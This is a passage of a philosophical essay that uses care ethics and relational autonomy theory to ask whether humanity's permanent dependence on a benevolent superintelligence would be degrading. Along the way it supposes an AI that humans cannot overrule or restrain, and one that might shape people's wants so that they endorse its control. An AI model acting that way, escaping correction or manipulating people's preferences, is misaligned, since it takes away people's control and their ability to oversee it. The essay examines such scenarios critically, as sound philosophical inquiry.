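# Is Permanent Dependence Degrading? Care Ethics, Relational Autonomy and Life Under Superintelligence

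## What is being asked, and what "degrading" can mean

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that if computers ran a country's economy or its nuclear defences and put efficiency ahead of ethics, people might never regain control and would survive "at their sufferance". He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The remark appeared in November 1970, near the end of *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a breathless *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute.

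Minsky may not have said it. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early predictions about AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that Darrach's article called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of the robot Shakey and credited it with abilities it did not have. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations in the article, and he later called its boldest forecast, human-level AI within three to eight years, "made up". Muehlhauser was still asking for a copy of the rebuttal in 2016, so it remains unclear whether Minsky denied the remark about pets. The remark raises a good question whether or not he made it.

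His worry, as Darrach tells it, was that machines might not care what became of people. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from the same remark but argues that even if the machines were kind, it would not help much: "The pets of kind owners are still pets." Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory, under which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if nobody ever does.

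There is a large body of thought that pulls the other way. Feminist philosophers and disability theorists have argued for decades that depending on others is an ordinary part of human life, and that people govern their own lives within relationships, with other people's help. If they are right, "dependent" is no insult, and the picture of humanity in the care of something stronger might deserve less horror than it usually gets. But they were writing about people who depend on people. Would their arguments still hold if all of humanity came to depend, permanently, on a benevolent superintelligence that did not depend on humanity? (A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains.)

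The last condition, that the machine does not need us, matters because it removes one reason to expect the machine to be kind. Samuel Butler gave that reason in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a playful letter to the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that humans would stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans, and would probably be "better off" domesticated, though he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. He expected machines to be kind because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, so that each race depended on the other.

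### Four things that travel together

Dependence here means needing another's help or forbearance to live or to pursue one's aims. It does not by itself imply anything about who decides. The image of the pet is a poor guide to dependence because it also implies that someone else decides. A pet needs feeding, obeys an owner, has no legal say in its own affairs and is less intelligent than its owner, and these four facts are separate.

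The simplest kind of dependence is needing help. A man who cannot dress himself needs someone to help him every morning, but if he employs the helper, he gives the orders.

Being under another's power is different from needing help, and a person can be in that position without needing any. A driver at a checkpoint wants nothing from the soldier except that he not shoot. This is dependence on forbearance, which is what "sufferance" means. *A Genealogy of Dependency* (Fraser and Gordon, 1994) quotes Edward Sparer, a lawyer for the American welfare rights movement, who separated power from need around 1970. Politicians complained that welfare made people dependent, meaning that claimants lived on the welfare cheque. Sparer answered that whether this was bad depended on whether a better source of income was available. He thought the real problem was that claimants depended on "the whim of the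 caseworker". His remedy was a legal right to the money, so that claimants would still need it but a caseworker could no longer withhold it on a whim.

A person can also have the legal status of a ward, which means that someone else makes binding decisions for her. This status may not match what she needs or what she is able to do. Coverture, a doctrine closely related to guardianship but distinct from it, absorbed a wife's legal identity into her husband's. A married woman could be able to earn wages and still have no legal control over them.

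The remaining item is being less able than someone else. A superintelligence would outdo every human at nearly everything, but that alone would not put anyone in its care or under its rule, just as losing to a grandmaster does not make a club chess player his ward. People have often confused being less able with being under another's care or rule, with ugly results. Fraser and Gordon recount that in older usage colonised peoples were dependent because an empire had conquered them, but the imperial culture of the nineteenth century treated dependence as a defect in those peoples that explained their conquest. Superior ability does matter when it brings power, though the objection is then to the power. Sparrow points out that writers on superintelligence generally assume it would bring power, since a far cleverer machine could defeat human attempts to restrain it.

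### How "dependent" became a reproach

The four things are hard to keep apart partly because the word "dependency" has covered all of them at different times. Fraser and Gordon distinguish four "registers" of the word. In the economic register, a person relies on someone else for subsistence. In the sociolegal register, she lacks a separate legal identity. In the political register, she is subject to an outside ruler, as in a colony. In the moral or psychological register, dependency is a character trait, such as weak will or neediness.

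The last of these barely existed before industrial capitalism. A dependant was someone who worked for another, as nearly everyone did, and an independent person owned enough property to live without labouring. Dependence meant lower rank but carried no personal disgrace. Fraser and Gordon report that English and American dictionaries record no pejorative use of the word before the early twentieth century. In Catholic and early Protestant thought, dependence on a master even had a respectable model in dependence on God. Radical Protestants instead treated submission to a master as close to idolatry.

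The change came when white workingmen, who had once called wage labour a kind of slavery, began to claim it as a form of independence. Those outside wage labour then came to stand for dependence: the pauper on poor relief, the colonial subject and the slave, and the housewife. People came to believe that charity had sapped the pauper's will. In the 1890s American reformers tried to spare the poor this stigma by calling them "dependent" instead of "pauper", but the stigma moved to the new word. In 1973 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a Democratic senator, wrote that dependency was "normal in the child, abnormal in the adult", and in 1980 the American Psychiatric Association made Dependent Personality Disorder an official diagnosis.

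Kittay's *Dependency* extends the older account to 2012, when Mitt Romney's description of 47 per cent of Americans as dependent was widely taken as an insult and hurt his presidential campaign. She also finds that none of the account's four registers covers the need for care that comes with infancy, illness, frailty and some impairments. She adds this need, which society did not create and cannot remove by law, as a fifth register called inevitable dependence.

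This history shows that contempt for dependence is recent and followed changes in work, law and politics, so a reader's flinch at the word "dependent" is weak evidence about the condition. The condition may still be harmful, because a word with a disreputable past can apply to something bad. Fraser and Gordon, who were tracing a keyword of American politics, grant that being on welfare may have demoralised many of the women who relied on it, and they say that a genealogy cannot settle how to respond.

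### What would make dependence degrading

Human rights law also uses the word "degrading". The best-known texts, which Waldron sets out in *Inhuman and Degrading Treatment*, are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. Both forbid degrading treatment, along with torture and inhuman treatment. Treatment is something one party does to another. The charge against permanent dependence is odder, because it may hold that a person's situation degrades her even when everyone treats her well. Three different things could make the charge true.

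Dependence can feel humiliating. The evidence is what people say, especially to someone who does not control their help, and what they do, such as going without rather than asking. During the Depression, many of the neediest Americans accepted public aid only after long hesitation and with great shame. Stigma may not be the only cause. Kittay, who defends dependence, concedes that relying on another person, or even on a piece of equipment, can leave anyone frustrated, angry and helpless. A person who is sincerely content with her situation does not feel humiliated by it, but her contentment does not answer the rest of the charge that dependence is degrading.

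Dependence can also lower a person's standing, in law or in the eyes of others. The evidence for this is public, even if the person affected has not noticed it. It includes who may vote, sign a contract or refuse an operation, and whether the doctor speaks to the patient or to her companion. Kittay describes how others often treat dependent adults as children, as incompetent, sexless and "cute". The American welfare system has treated much the same need in very different ways. Old-age and unemployment insurance came as an entitlement, without supervision, while aid to poor mothers came with means tests, home visits and inquiries into their morals. Both groups lived on public money, so receiving it cannot explain the difference in their standing.

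"Degrading" in the sense of losing standing is hard to apply when all of humanity is dependent. If everyone were a ward, no human could look down on another for being one, much as in the preindustrial world, where almost everyone answered to somebody. Any standing people lost would have to be in relation to the superintelligence, or the standing they once had from running their common affairs themselves.

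Finally, dependence can wear away a person's capacities. This is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires comparing what she can do now with what she could do before, or with what similar people can do under other arrangements. It also helps to know whether the ability returns when the helper steps back. Without such a comparison, we can easily blame the help for a loss that the illness caused. Nineteenth-century charity experts were confident that relief corrupted the pauper's character, but they also believed that bad character caused poverty, so they could treat almost any pauper as evidence for their theory.

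Better evidence comes from the gerontologist Margret Baltes, whose work Kittay draws on. Baltes studied frail old people in supported housing and distinguished two ways in which they stop doing things for themselves. In learned helplessness, a person gives up trying because her efforts have no predictable effect. In learned dependency, she asks for help because asking brings company, while managing alone brings little response. Yet some of the people in the study accepted help with tasks they could still have done with great effort, and used the energy they saved for things they cared about more. The disuse of a skill is therefore not enough to show erosion, because it also matters what else the person can now do.

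Any of these three can occur without the others. A king whose servants dress him feels no shame and has the highest standing in the land, though he may never learn to dress himself. A man who hates being bathed by a stranger may still keep every right and ability he had. There are also objections beyond these three. Sparrow's main one is that the pets of an AI would be unfree, which could be true even if they were cheerful and had all their faculties.

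### Four cases

Four examples will carry the argument.

The first is a woman with severe cognitive disabilities who will need others all her life to feed her, wash her and keep her safe. Her situation resembles that of Kittay's daughter.

In the second case, a man with a physical impairment cannot get out of bed or dress without help. He hires an assistant, tells her what to do and when, and can replace her if she does it badly.

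The third person is an adult under full guardianship, which means a court has given someone else the power to decide where she lives, how to spend her money and what medical treatment she receives. Her guardian is honest, patient and fond of her.

The fourth is the satisfied ward, whom a benevolent superintelligence looks after well. She is content, and she can neither leave nor overrule it.

| Case | Needs help | Under another's power | Legal ward | Less able than the helper |
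|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with severe cognitive disabilities | Yes, for life | Yes, in most of her daily life | Depends on local law | Yes |
| Man who directs an assistant | Yes, daily | Little, while he can hire and dismiss | No | In some physical tasks |
| Adult under kindly guardianship | Some, perhaps less than the court believed | Yes, though a court stands above the guardian | Yes | Perhaps |
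| Satisfied ward | Yes, permanently | Yes, with nobody above the superintelligence | Not necessarily | Yes, in nearly everything |

The ward's entry is "not necessarily" because humanity could be a ward in substance without being one in law. It could keep its constitutions, courts and elections and still be unable to overrule the superintelligence on anything that mattered.

Nobody has built such a system or lived under one, so evidence about human dependence bears on her case only by analogy. The case also assumes, generously, that the superintelligence is benevolent and will stay so, that it is competent at giving care, that it needs nothing from people in return, and that everyone else is in the same position as she is. Sparrow doubts that anyone could guarantee the benevolence, and he may well be right. The case includes it anyway, because a superintelligence that might turn cruel would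 be objectionable for reasons that have little to do with dependence. The case leaves open whether she weighed her life and found it good or the superintelligence arranged for her to find it so.

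## The care ethics case that dependence is compatible with dignity

The woman in the first of the four cases has a real counterpart in Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay. Sesha has cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability. She cannot speak, walk unaided, or wash, dress or feed herself, and this will not change much. Philosophers have usually tied human dignity to reason and choice, which leaves it unclear whether Sesha has dignity. Kittay thinks philosophers should abandon that view.

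She works in care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from the relation between a person who needs looking after and the person who does it. (Most theories of justice start from agreements among adults who can look after themselves.) Her argument about dignity runs through several works and comes to this:

1. Everyone depends on others for part of life: in infancy, in illness and often in old age.
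2. No society lasts unless some people look after those who cannot look after themselves.
3. If dignity required independence, people like Sesha would not have it, and yet they are our equals.
4. So the dignity that people share equally must rest on something other than independence.

The controversial claim is that people like Sesha are our equals. Everyone agrees that babies need feeding and that someone has to feed them, but a person could accept both points and still rank dependent adults below everyone else. Some philosophers have denied that such people are our equals almost in passing. Kittay quotes Steven Lukes, who in 1975 based equal respect on the capacity to form intentions and purposes, which he said everyone has "except the mentally defective or deranged". John Rawls, whose theory of justice Kittay criticises at most length, imagined citizens as people who cooperate fully over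 a complete life. Martha Nussbaum explained in her 2001 review of Kittay's book *Love's Labor* for The New York Review of Books that Rawls left the care of everyone else for legislators to settle after the basic institutions were in place.

### Sesha and the towel

Kittay, in *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, uses an incident to argue that dependence is compatible with dignity. Sesha, then 32, had just moved into a home for people with multiple disabilities. She was being wheeled back from the bathroom, draped in a towel, along a corridor near the public rooms when the director of the agency walked in. The director was dismayed. She explained that young men who lived or worked there might see Sesha like this, and that this was an offence to her dignity. She had the staff convert an equipment room further back in the home to a bedroom, and Sesha moved there.

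It is not obvious what the offence was, since other people handle Sesha's body all day and she may not have minded. Kittay suggests that Sesha might have hated it and been unable to say so, felt a vague discomfort, or learned from years of intimate handling to put up with it. In all of these cases the usual account explains the director's reaction well enough, because Sesha would not have chosen to appear that way. But Sesha may be incapable of that kind of embarrassment. If so, either the director was mistaken or dignity depends on something besides choice.

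Kittay considers simpler explanations. The director may have thought it was worth moving Sesha as long as she might mind. Or perhaps dignity belongs to humanity as a group, so that there are things one must not do to any human being, whatever that person's own abilities. Kittay finds group dignity too limited because it only prohibits certain treatment, while the dignity of other adults also gives people a reason to help them do what they are capable of doing.

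The incident shows that a conscientious professional treated Sesha as having dignity, but not that she was right to. A sceptic can say that she was imagining how she herself would have felt. One of the director's memories makes a better case. Around 1960 she had worked in a large state institution where staff marched ten or twelve naked men at a time through the dormitory and hosed them down. Even if none of the men minded, it is hard to believe that this was all right. Linda Barclay, a political philosopher at Monash University, offers one reason. She writes that we treat people according to where we think they stand in the social hierarchy, and that a low place is especially dangerous for the very dependent. If staff may hose people down in a group, they may do other things to them as well.

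Kittay adds that some of the worst abuses accustom people to mistreatment, so somebody else has to judge that they have been wronged. She acknowledges that outsiders can misjudge this too. Some dwarfs who were thrown by contestants in a game said that the work gave them an income and a life with dignity. Still, if she is right that people can get used to mistreatment, that is one more reason not to rely on the ward's contentment.

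Sesha loves music, water, good food and company. Nussbaum bases human dignity on a list of capabilities that includes practical reasoning and political life, and she has called lives like Sesha's tragic because so many of those capabilities are out of reach. Kittay replies that she thought so too at first, but learned otherwise from Sesha and other disabled people. She concludes that basing dignity on any standard of human functioning will exclude some people.

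### "Some mother's child"

Kittay looks for the basis of dignity in a relationship. People sometimes say of an enemy soldier, a criminal or a man sleeping in a doorway that he too is some mother's child, and Kittay interprets this as a claim to equality. The claim is unusual, since I am a mother's child only because someone else mothered me, whereas reason is a property I have by myself. By "mother" she means anyone who took responsibility for a helpless person and came to see that person's well-being as bound up with their own, whether or not they are a woman or a biological parent. Infants who get no care soon die, so everyone who has grown up has had some.

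A carer puts her own wishes aside for someone who may never repay her, which would make little sense unless that person mattered in her own right. Kittay writes that in doing so, the carer infuses the other person with her own worth. This is why an injury to a child also injures its mother, as in the images of Mary grieving over Christ.

Kittay gives two answers about an infant whom everyone abandons. In a society like ours, some people would have taken the child in, and their willingness is enough for us to say that abandoning it violated its dignity. But if nobody in the community would have cared for the infant, she accepts that it did not yet have equal dignity, though it may have had the group kind. This is a bad result for a theory that was meant to leave nobody out, because unwanted infants most need a dignity that does not depend on being wanted.

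The trouble comes from Kittay's claim that caring relationships "at once confer and acknowledge" a person's worth. If care confers worth, the unwanted infant has none. It is safer to say that care acknowledges worth the infant already has, though being some mother's child is then a vivid reminder of dignity and not its source. This reading doesn't explain what dignity is based on, but it is enough to block the inference from "she depends on others" to "she has less dignity".

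The choice between the readings also matters for the satisfied ward. On the stronger reading, the carer's worth is essential, since Kittay ties our dignity to care from someone "who is herself worthy of care". A superintelligence is not anyone's child, but it might still have some worth to pass on, because Kittay does not reserve dignity for human beings. Nobody knows whether it does, so the dignity of a person whom only machines had ever looked after would be in doubt. On the safer reading, the ward's dignity does not depend on who looks after her.

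### Who looks after the carer

*Vulnerability as a Category of Historical Analysis* recalls that Kittay's terms for the two sides of a caring relationship come from Martha Fineman, a legal theorist at Emory University. Sesha's dependence is inevitable, because no reform or ramp will enable her to feed herself. The dependence of the person who feeds her is derivative. Someone who spends her days looking after another has less time to earn money or attend to herself, so she comes to need support even though she is healthy. *A State That Supports Families, or a State-Shaped Family?*, in The New Atlantis, makes the same point about mothers, who become needy because their babies need them.

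Sesha cannot repay her carers. If fairness meant returning a favour to the person who did it, they would lose out. Kittay's answer, in *Love's Labor*, is a principle she calls doulia, after the doula, who mostly looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. Kittay extends this to society. Those who care for dependent people have a claim on everyone else for the means to do it without ruin, and those who support them will one day have a claim of their own. A carer's interests may have to wait, but nobody has the right to sacrifice them. According to Nussbaum's review, Kittay favours a direct payment to people who care for dependants at home, whatever their income. Nussbaum also mentions Kittay's unease that the women who do most of the paid care work, including in homes like Kittay's, get neither good wages nor much respect.

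The principle fills a gap in the view that dignity is a matter of choice. Suppose a quadriplegic woman keeps her dignity because an assistant faithfully carries out her decisions. The assistant spends the day setting aside her own will, so what happens to the assistant's dignity? Kittay raises this problem against some advocates of independent living, with whom she has a longer dispute.

A superintelligence that needed nothing would have no derivative dependence, so doulia would be unnecessary. That would be a gain, because much of the injustice Kittay describes falls on carers, and a carer that never tires and has no children of its own at home cannot suffer it.

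Kittay advises dependent people to manage their dependence instead of denying it, as the old people in Baltes's study did when they accepted help to save their strength. She wants societies to do the same by admitting that dependence will occur, providing for it, and looking for the places where it goes wrong. She distrusts the popular argument that support pays for itself by making disabled people productive, because it gives no reason to support people who will never be productive. Managing one's dependence takes some control, however. Baltes's residents could have turned the help down. If the satisfied ward cannot, the superintelligence is managing her dependence for her.

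### Fineman and MacIntyre

Fineman shares Kittay's starting point and applies it to law. In *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008), she describes vulnerability as universal and constant. In *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (2017), she criticizes liberal democracies for writing laws for an imaginary person who is autonomous and self-sufficient. Real people have bodies that fail, and they rely on institutions that may fail them. Vulnerability in this sense is broader than dependence. A healthy woman of thirty is as vulnerable as anyone, but she becomes dependent only when she breaks a leg or, as an account from New Legal Realism adds, when she has to rely on a family or a market to get by.

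Fineman concludes from this that the state has a duty to respond to vulnerability through the way it sets up schools, workplaces, hospitals and other institutions. This duty does not depend on any person loving another, which makes her theory easier than Kittay's to apply to a superintelligence. A superintelligence could look like a faster version of the responsive state she asks for. But Fineman, in *The Vulnerable Subject and the Responsive State*, also holds that autonomy does not come naturally and that a society must cultivate it in its members. A responsive institution must therefore be judged partly by what people become able to do, and one that met every need but left people no better at running their lives would fail that part of the test.

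Alasdair MacIntyre, best known for reviving Aristotle's ethics, goes further in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), where he argues that a sound ethics must remember that we are dependent, rational and animals. Araújo (2022), in *Reconhecimento moral e jurídico de pessoas com deficiência na ética do cuidado*, discusses his account alongside Kittay's. For MacIntyre, a child becomes an "independent practical reasoner", someone able to judge for herself what is good and how to pursue it, only because others look after her for years without weighing what they give up. She never stops needing other people. He also holds that everyone has a place on a single scale of disability and moves along it over a lifetime. People therefore need both the virtues of independence and what he calls the virtues of acknowledged dependence, such as knowing how to ask for and accept help.

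Kittay has adopted the phrase, but she disagrees with MacIntyre about what care is for. In his account, care's great achievement is to produce independent reasoners. She agrees that nobody learns to reason without care, but objects to treating care as merely a means to something higher. Sesha will never become a practical reasoner, but that does not make caring for her a failure.

MacIntyre says that people like Sesha need a proxy, a "second self" who speaks for them as they would have spoken. Araújo quotes one of his defenders, who adds that such people flourish to the extent that their communities meet their needs. Araújo doubts that anyone can speak for another person so faithfully. Kittay, who often has to speak for her daughter, calls the claim to be a second self impossible and presumptuous. Araújo also reports the complaint that MacIntyre writes for carers and treats disabled people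 mainly as opportunities for others to be virtuous.

On this point, Kittay has the stronger argument about Sesha, and MacIntyre has the stronger argument about most other people. It would be cruel to judge Sesha's care by whether it makes her a reasoner, but negligent not to judge a schoolchild's care that way. The same test applies to the satisfied ward's care, since nothing in her case implies that she cannot reason.

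Araújo lists four reasons that MacIntyre gives for looking after others: I received care when I needed it, this person could have been me, caring will improve my character, and it is my role. A superintelligence never had a childhood and will not have a stroke, so the first two reasons do not apply to it. It might still have a duty to care. Chadha-Sridhar (2026), in *Why do we Owe Duties to Care?*, traces such duties to natural duties, which we have without having agreed to them, and holds that particular relationships trigger them. On that account, a carer can have the duty without ever having needed care or being likely to need it. But MacIntyre's first two reasons are the ones most people would give, and they are also reasons to think of the person receiving care as one's equal.

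### Death is universal too

The obvious objection to all three thinkers is that something can happen to everyone and still be bad, as with death. Dependence may likewise be both universal and awful.

Kittay anticipates the objection and replies that we dread some inevitable things, such as death, but accept most of them. Everyone needs food, for example, and people have made meals, family life and a good deal of art out of that need. This is true, but it does not show whether dependence is more like the need for food or more like death.

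A better reply is that death, however bad, does not degrade anyone. Being mortal gives nobody a lower standing, because everyone else is mortal too. Similarly, the fact that everyone is dependent at some point is rather good evidence that dependence does not make one person inferior to another, though it is weak evidence that dependence is harmless. A nurse, for example, was once a baby and may one day need a nurse. Kittay mostly uses the universality of dependence in this way too, when she calls people without disabilities "temporarily abled" and says that a disabled person occupies a moment in every life.

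Dependence also differs from death in that it brings goods that people could hardly get without it. Kittay (2011), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, cites the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who found that some high-school girls defined dependence as the opposite of independence and others as the opposite of isolation. Kittay also recounts that the comedian Richard Pryor, after multiple sclerosis left him unable to cross a room alone, told a radio interviewer that the disease was the best thing that had ever happened to him. He explained that he had never been able to trust anyone and now had to learn.

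The reply has limits. Everyone is dependent for a time, but usually only in part. Sesha's dependence is total and lifelong, so other people's experience of flu or a broken hip is not much of a guide to it. Universal need is also compatible with a great deal of subordination. Everyone needs someone to clean up after them, for example, but people with less power usually do the cleaning. *When Care and Violence Converge* cites the political theorist Joan Tronto, who argues that the needs of the privileged are the most likely to be met and that the way societies distribute care helps to keep other people down.

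The limits are more serious for humanity under a superintelligence, because the superintelligence would not share the condition of dependence. In the comparison with death, it would be like an immortal among mortals. The best reply to the objection therefore defends people's standing with one another but leaves open their standing with the superintelligence.

### What the care has to be like

Kittay does not think that just any dependence is compatible with dignity. She says that unjust institutions create many kinds that are needless and stultifying, and that a carer who controls the intimate details of someone's life can be oppressive. Her conclusion holds only where the care is good, and her writings contain at least six conditions on that:

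- The carer does the work with real concern for the person, since without it she will not notice what the person needs.
- She tries to see what the person wants from that person's own point of view.
- The person is able to take up what she offers, and does take it up, as care.
- The carer leaves the person as much control over her own life as she is capable of exercising.
- The carer does not dominate, by which Kittay means misusing her power and not merely having it.
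- Other people support the carer.

She illustrates the second with a story about Peggy, who looked after Sesha for years. Peggy was trying to get Sesha to do exercises a therapist had ordered, but Sesha would not pay attention. Then Peggy followed Sesha's gaze and saw that she was watching a leaf fall.

The third condition has caused the most argument. Kittay told Marieke Potma in *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care* (2016) that help becomes care only when the person it is for takes it up as care. An unconscious patient's body can do this by responding to treatment. Someone with a mind of her own has to endorse the help in some way, if only afterwards. Parents tell themselves that their children will thank them later, but Kittay said that if the children never do, "maybe what you did wasn't care". The condition is meant to rule out paternalism, or "maternalism"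 as she calls it, by definition.

Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, argues that a person's endorsement is neither a reliable sign of good care nor much protection against paternalistic abuse. He proposes an objective standard instead, adapted from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, for whom a person's good is roughly what someone who cared about her would rationally want for her sake. Engster adds that the carer must be attentive, responsive and respectful. The case of the satisfied ward supports his worry about endorsement. She endorses everything the superintelligence does for her, so her care is complete in Kittay's sense, but it would be just as complete if the superintelligence had arranged for her to endorse it. Kittay's own remark about people who grow used to mistreatment also supports Engster's worry. But somebody has to apply his standard, and in the ward's world the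 superintelligence would be the best-informed judge of what is good for her.

Of the other conditions, the one about control is the hardest for the superintelligence to meet. It could be as watchful as Peggy, never misuse its power, and let the ward decide what to eat, where to live and whom to marry. But she would still have no share in deciding how it treats her, and if she is capable of one, the superintelligence fails the condition. An adult under kindly guardianship has the same complaint if the court underestimated her abilities.

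### Humiliation, standing and erosion

The argument is strongest against the charge that dependence lowers a person's standing, but it answers only part of that charge. If Kittay is right, nobody is worth less for needing help, and people who treat Sesha as though she were worth less are making a mistake. But standing also includes having a say, and someone can have full moral worth without having one. Nussbaum raised this problem in her review. She agreed that dignity does not require independence, but she thought Kittay came close to imagining the state as a universal mother, and she asked whether "some mother's child" was an adequate image of a citizen. In her view, a citizen also needs liberty and the chance to form a plan of life, and even Sesha needs a space of her own in which to give and receive love, free from confinement and mockery. Nussbaum was writing about dependence on a state,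 where citizens can at least vote.

Kittay's argument helps a little against humiliation. Some of the shame of needing help comes from the belief that it makes one a lesser person, and people who accept her argument can drop that belief. The good carers she describes may remove more of the shame by turning an unpleasant task into an occasion for trust. Pryor found something like this, but Kittay does not claim that everyone will.

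Sesha's good life does not rebut the charge that dependence wears away people's capacities. She never had the power of practical reasoning, so she did not lose it by depending on others, and her life is not evidence about what happens to people who do. A person born deaf can have a full and dignified life, but deafening someone is still a serious injury. Fineman and MacIntyre are more useful here because they expect care to build abilities in people who can acquire them. By their standard, a superintelligence that looked after people so thoroughly that they stopped learning to judge for themselves would be caring for them badly, even if they loved it.

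## Autonomy within relationships, and whether a satisfied ward has it

Autonomy, as philosophers use the word, is mostly a matter of judging for oneself and living by that judgement. An autonomous person governs her own life and acts on her own motives and values. Since the 1980s, feminist philosophers have been revising the idea so that people who depend on others can have autonomy. On several of the resulting theories, the satisfied ward can have it too, even though she can neither leave nor overrule her carer.

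### The complaint against the self-sufficient chooser

Thomas Hobbes imagined men springing out of the earth like mushrooms, with no obligations to anyone. Keller (1997), in *Autonomy, Relationality, and Feminist Ethics*, reports that the philosopher Seyla Benhabib called this the ultimate picture of autonomy in a tradition that runs from Hobbes to Rawls. A man in this picture is bound only by rules he gave himself and relationships he chose. People who have spent years bringing up children or nursing a parent will find it hard to see their own lives in it.

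Keller adds two complaints from care ethics. The first is that Immanuel Kant's autonomous agent decides by impartial rules and sets feeling aside, which is an odd way to decide whether to sit up with a sick friend. The second is that philosophers have treated autonomy as the highest human achievement and largely neglected the ability to keep a relationship going, which is arguably just as great an achievement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that if being a woman involves valuing relationships, and being autonomous requires repudiating them, women lose the social and political advantages of being considered autonomous.

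Most feminists kept the idea of autonomy because they needed it to describe what was wrong with some of the relationships that care ethics praised. Sandra Bartky wrote of an "epistemic and ethical lean" in women who merge with the men they love and adopt their view of the world. It is hard to say what such a woman has lost without some notion of thinking for oneself. Feminists therefore had to find a notion of autonomy that was compatible with needing other people but not with the lean Bartky described.

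### What "relational" can mean

The result was relational autonomy, a label that covers two different claims. The causal claim is that relationships build the capacity for autonomy, much as MacIntyre says of practical reasoning, and that a bad upbringing can stunt this capacity. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, observes that few people deny this. The stronger, constitutive claim, as Baumann (2008) defines it in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, is that a person's autonomy consists at least partly in her social environment or standing.

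On the causal claim, autonomy is like the ability to play the piano. A pianist needs teachers to acquire the skill, but she keeps it without them. On the constitutive claim, autonomy is more like holding public office, because even the ablest candidate does not hold office unless other people elect or appoint her.

*The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader 2020) retells an example from the philosopher Marina Oshana that shows how the claims differ. Two women come to endorse life as a submissive housewife through the same psychological process, but one of them lives in a society that gives her no way out. If relationships only help to cause autonomy, the two women are equally autonomous, since they don't differ psychologically. On a constitutive theory like Oshana's, the woman who could leave is more autonomous.

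The causal claim gives some reason for optimism about the satisfied ward, because a superintelligence might be the best teacher anyone ever had and could raise people who reflect more carefully than we do. On the constitutive claim, those people's autonomy also depends on the position they would be in.

### The housewife who always defers

Much of the debate is about another housewife, whom Thomas Hill invented in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Nobody forces her to live this way, and she is happy.

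On procedural theories, her autonomy depends on how she came by her wants and whether she stands behind them, not on what the wants are for. Harry Frankfurt, whose work in the 1970s helped start the modern discussion, held that a desire is a person's own if she wholeheartedly identifies with it. Hill's housewife seems to pass this test easily, since she has no mixed feelings about her role, but so would someone whose wants a hypnotist had installed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls this the problem of manipulation, and later proceduralists have tried to solve it by examining a desire's history.

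John Christman sets two conditions for autonomy. The person must be competent, meaning able to reason and to appraise her own life, and she must not be alienated from her desire. She is alienated from it, and it is not her own, if she would judge it badly or feel repelled by it after learning how she came to have it.

Marilyn Friedman says that a person is autonomous when she acts on wants she has reflected on and endorsed. On this view, a woman who stays with a violent husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage can still count as autonomous, if those beliefs are what she really cares about. Friedman adds that pressure makes the woman's reflections less reliable, and that she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects such norms.

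Diana Meyers thinks of autonomy as a set of skills that we learn from other people. They include imagining several solutions to a problem, picturing how each would turn out, and noticing one's pride or shame and asking whether it is deserved. A person exercises these skills when she asks, "Could I bear to be the sort of person who can do that?" In Meyers's view, a sexist upbringing can leave a woman good at deciding particular matters but poor at deciding large ones, such as whether to have children.

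All three theorists refuse to rule out any way of life in advance. They want to distinguish governing oneself from living rightly, partly because treating them as the same gives people an excuse to interfere with anyone whose way of life they dislike.

None of them was writing about superintelligence, but their conditions can be applied to the ward. On Christman's test, she is autonomous if she would remain content after learning the whole history of her contentment. She probably would if she had weighed her life and found it good. If the superintelligence had arranged for her to find it good, she might be appalled, and she would then fail the test. Paul Benson has pointed out a weakness in the test. He describes a successful eighteen-year-old student who has absorbed the fashion industry's idea of beauty so thoroughly that she would not have resisted it even if she had been aware of absorbing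 it. If the superintelligence shaped the ward's wants very thoroughly, she would pass the test for the same reason.

It is less obvious that the ward is autonomous on Friedman's theory. Martin notes a proviso that the person must not be "overly subjected to coercive pressures or the controlling power of another person" while she reflects. The ward could meet this proviso even though she lives under another's power, because a superintelligence could have power over her life without controlling her thinking. Friedman also requires that the world not severely constrain a person in acting on the values she has affirmed. The ward meets this condition precariously, because she meets it only while she happens to want what she has.

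Meyers's theory gives the least certain answer of the three. She has discussed education programmes for women in communities that practise genital cutting, one of which asked the women to imagine the lives of others who shared their religion but not their culture. If everybody is a ward, a ward can compare her life only with history and fiction, and her skill at imagining alternatives may decline because she has so little to draw on. The words available to her also matter. Martin cites the observation that a man will find it hard to value being a stay-at-home father where the phrase is a euphemism for unemployment. A ward might likewise find it hard to value "running our own affairs" if her society treated the phrase as a euphemism for recklessness.

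For a proceduralist, the ward's inability to leave does not settle whether she is autonomous. Keller discusses relationships that people do not choose and can never fully leave, such as those with parents and siblings. She argues that a woman who looks after relatives can still exercise autonomy within those relationships by deciding how much time and attention to give. A daughter who visits only on Sundays is still part of her family, but she has some say over what she gives it. It is less clear how the ward could limit her dealings with a superintelligence that ran the food supply.

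Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, defends the procedural approach by applying it over time. She would examine a choice at its beginning, in the present and in the future, checking each time for competence and the ability to engage with perspectives other than one's own. On this view, someone can choose deference autonomously, or drift into a way of life and come to embrace it later. One of her examples is a woman who treasures her arranged marriage but will not consider one for her daughter, which reveals how she feels about the way her own began. This is a good test for the ward. The generation that first handed control to a superintelligence might have debated it for years, while their grandchildren would be born into the arrangement. If a ward said she was content but would not wish the same life on her daughter, we would learn something about how her dependence began.

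### Self-worth and answerability

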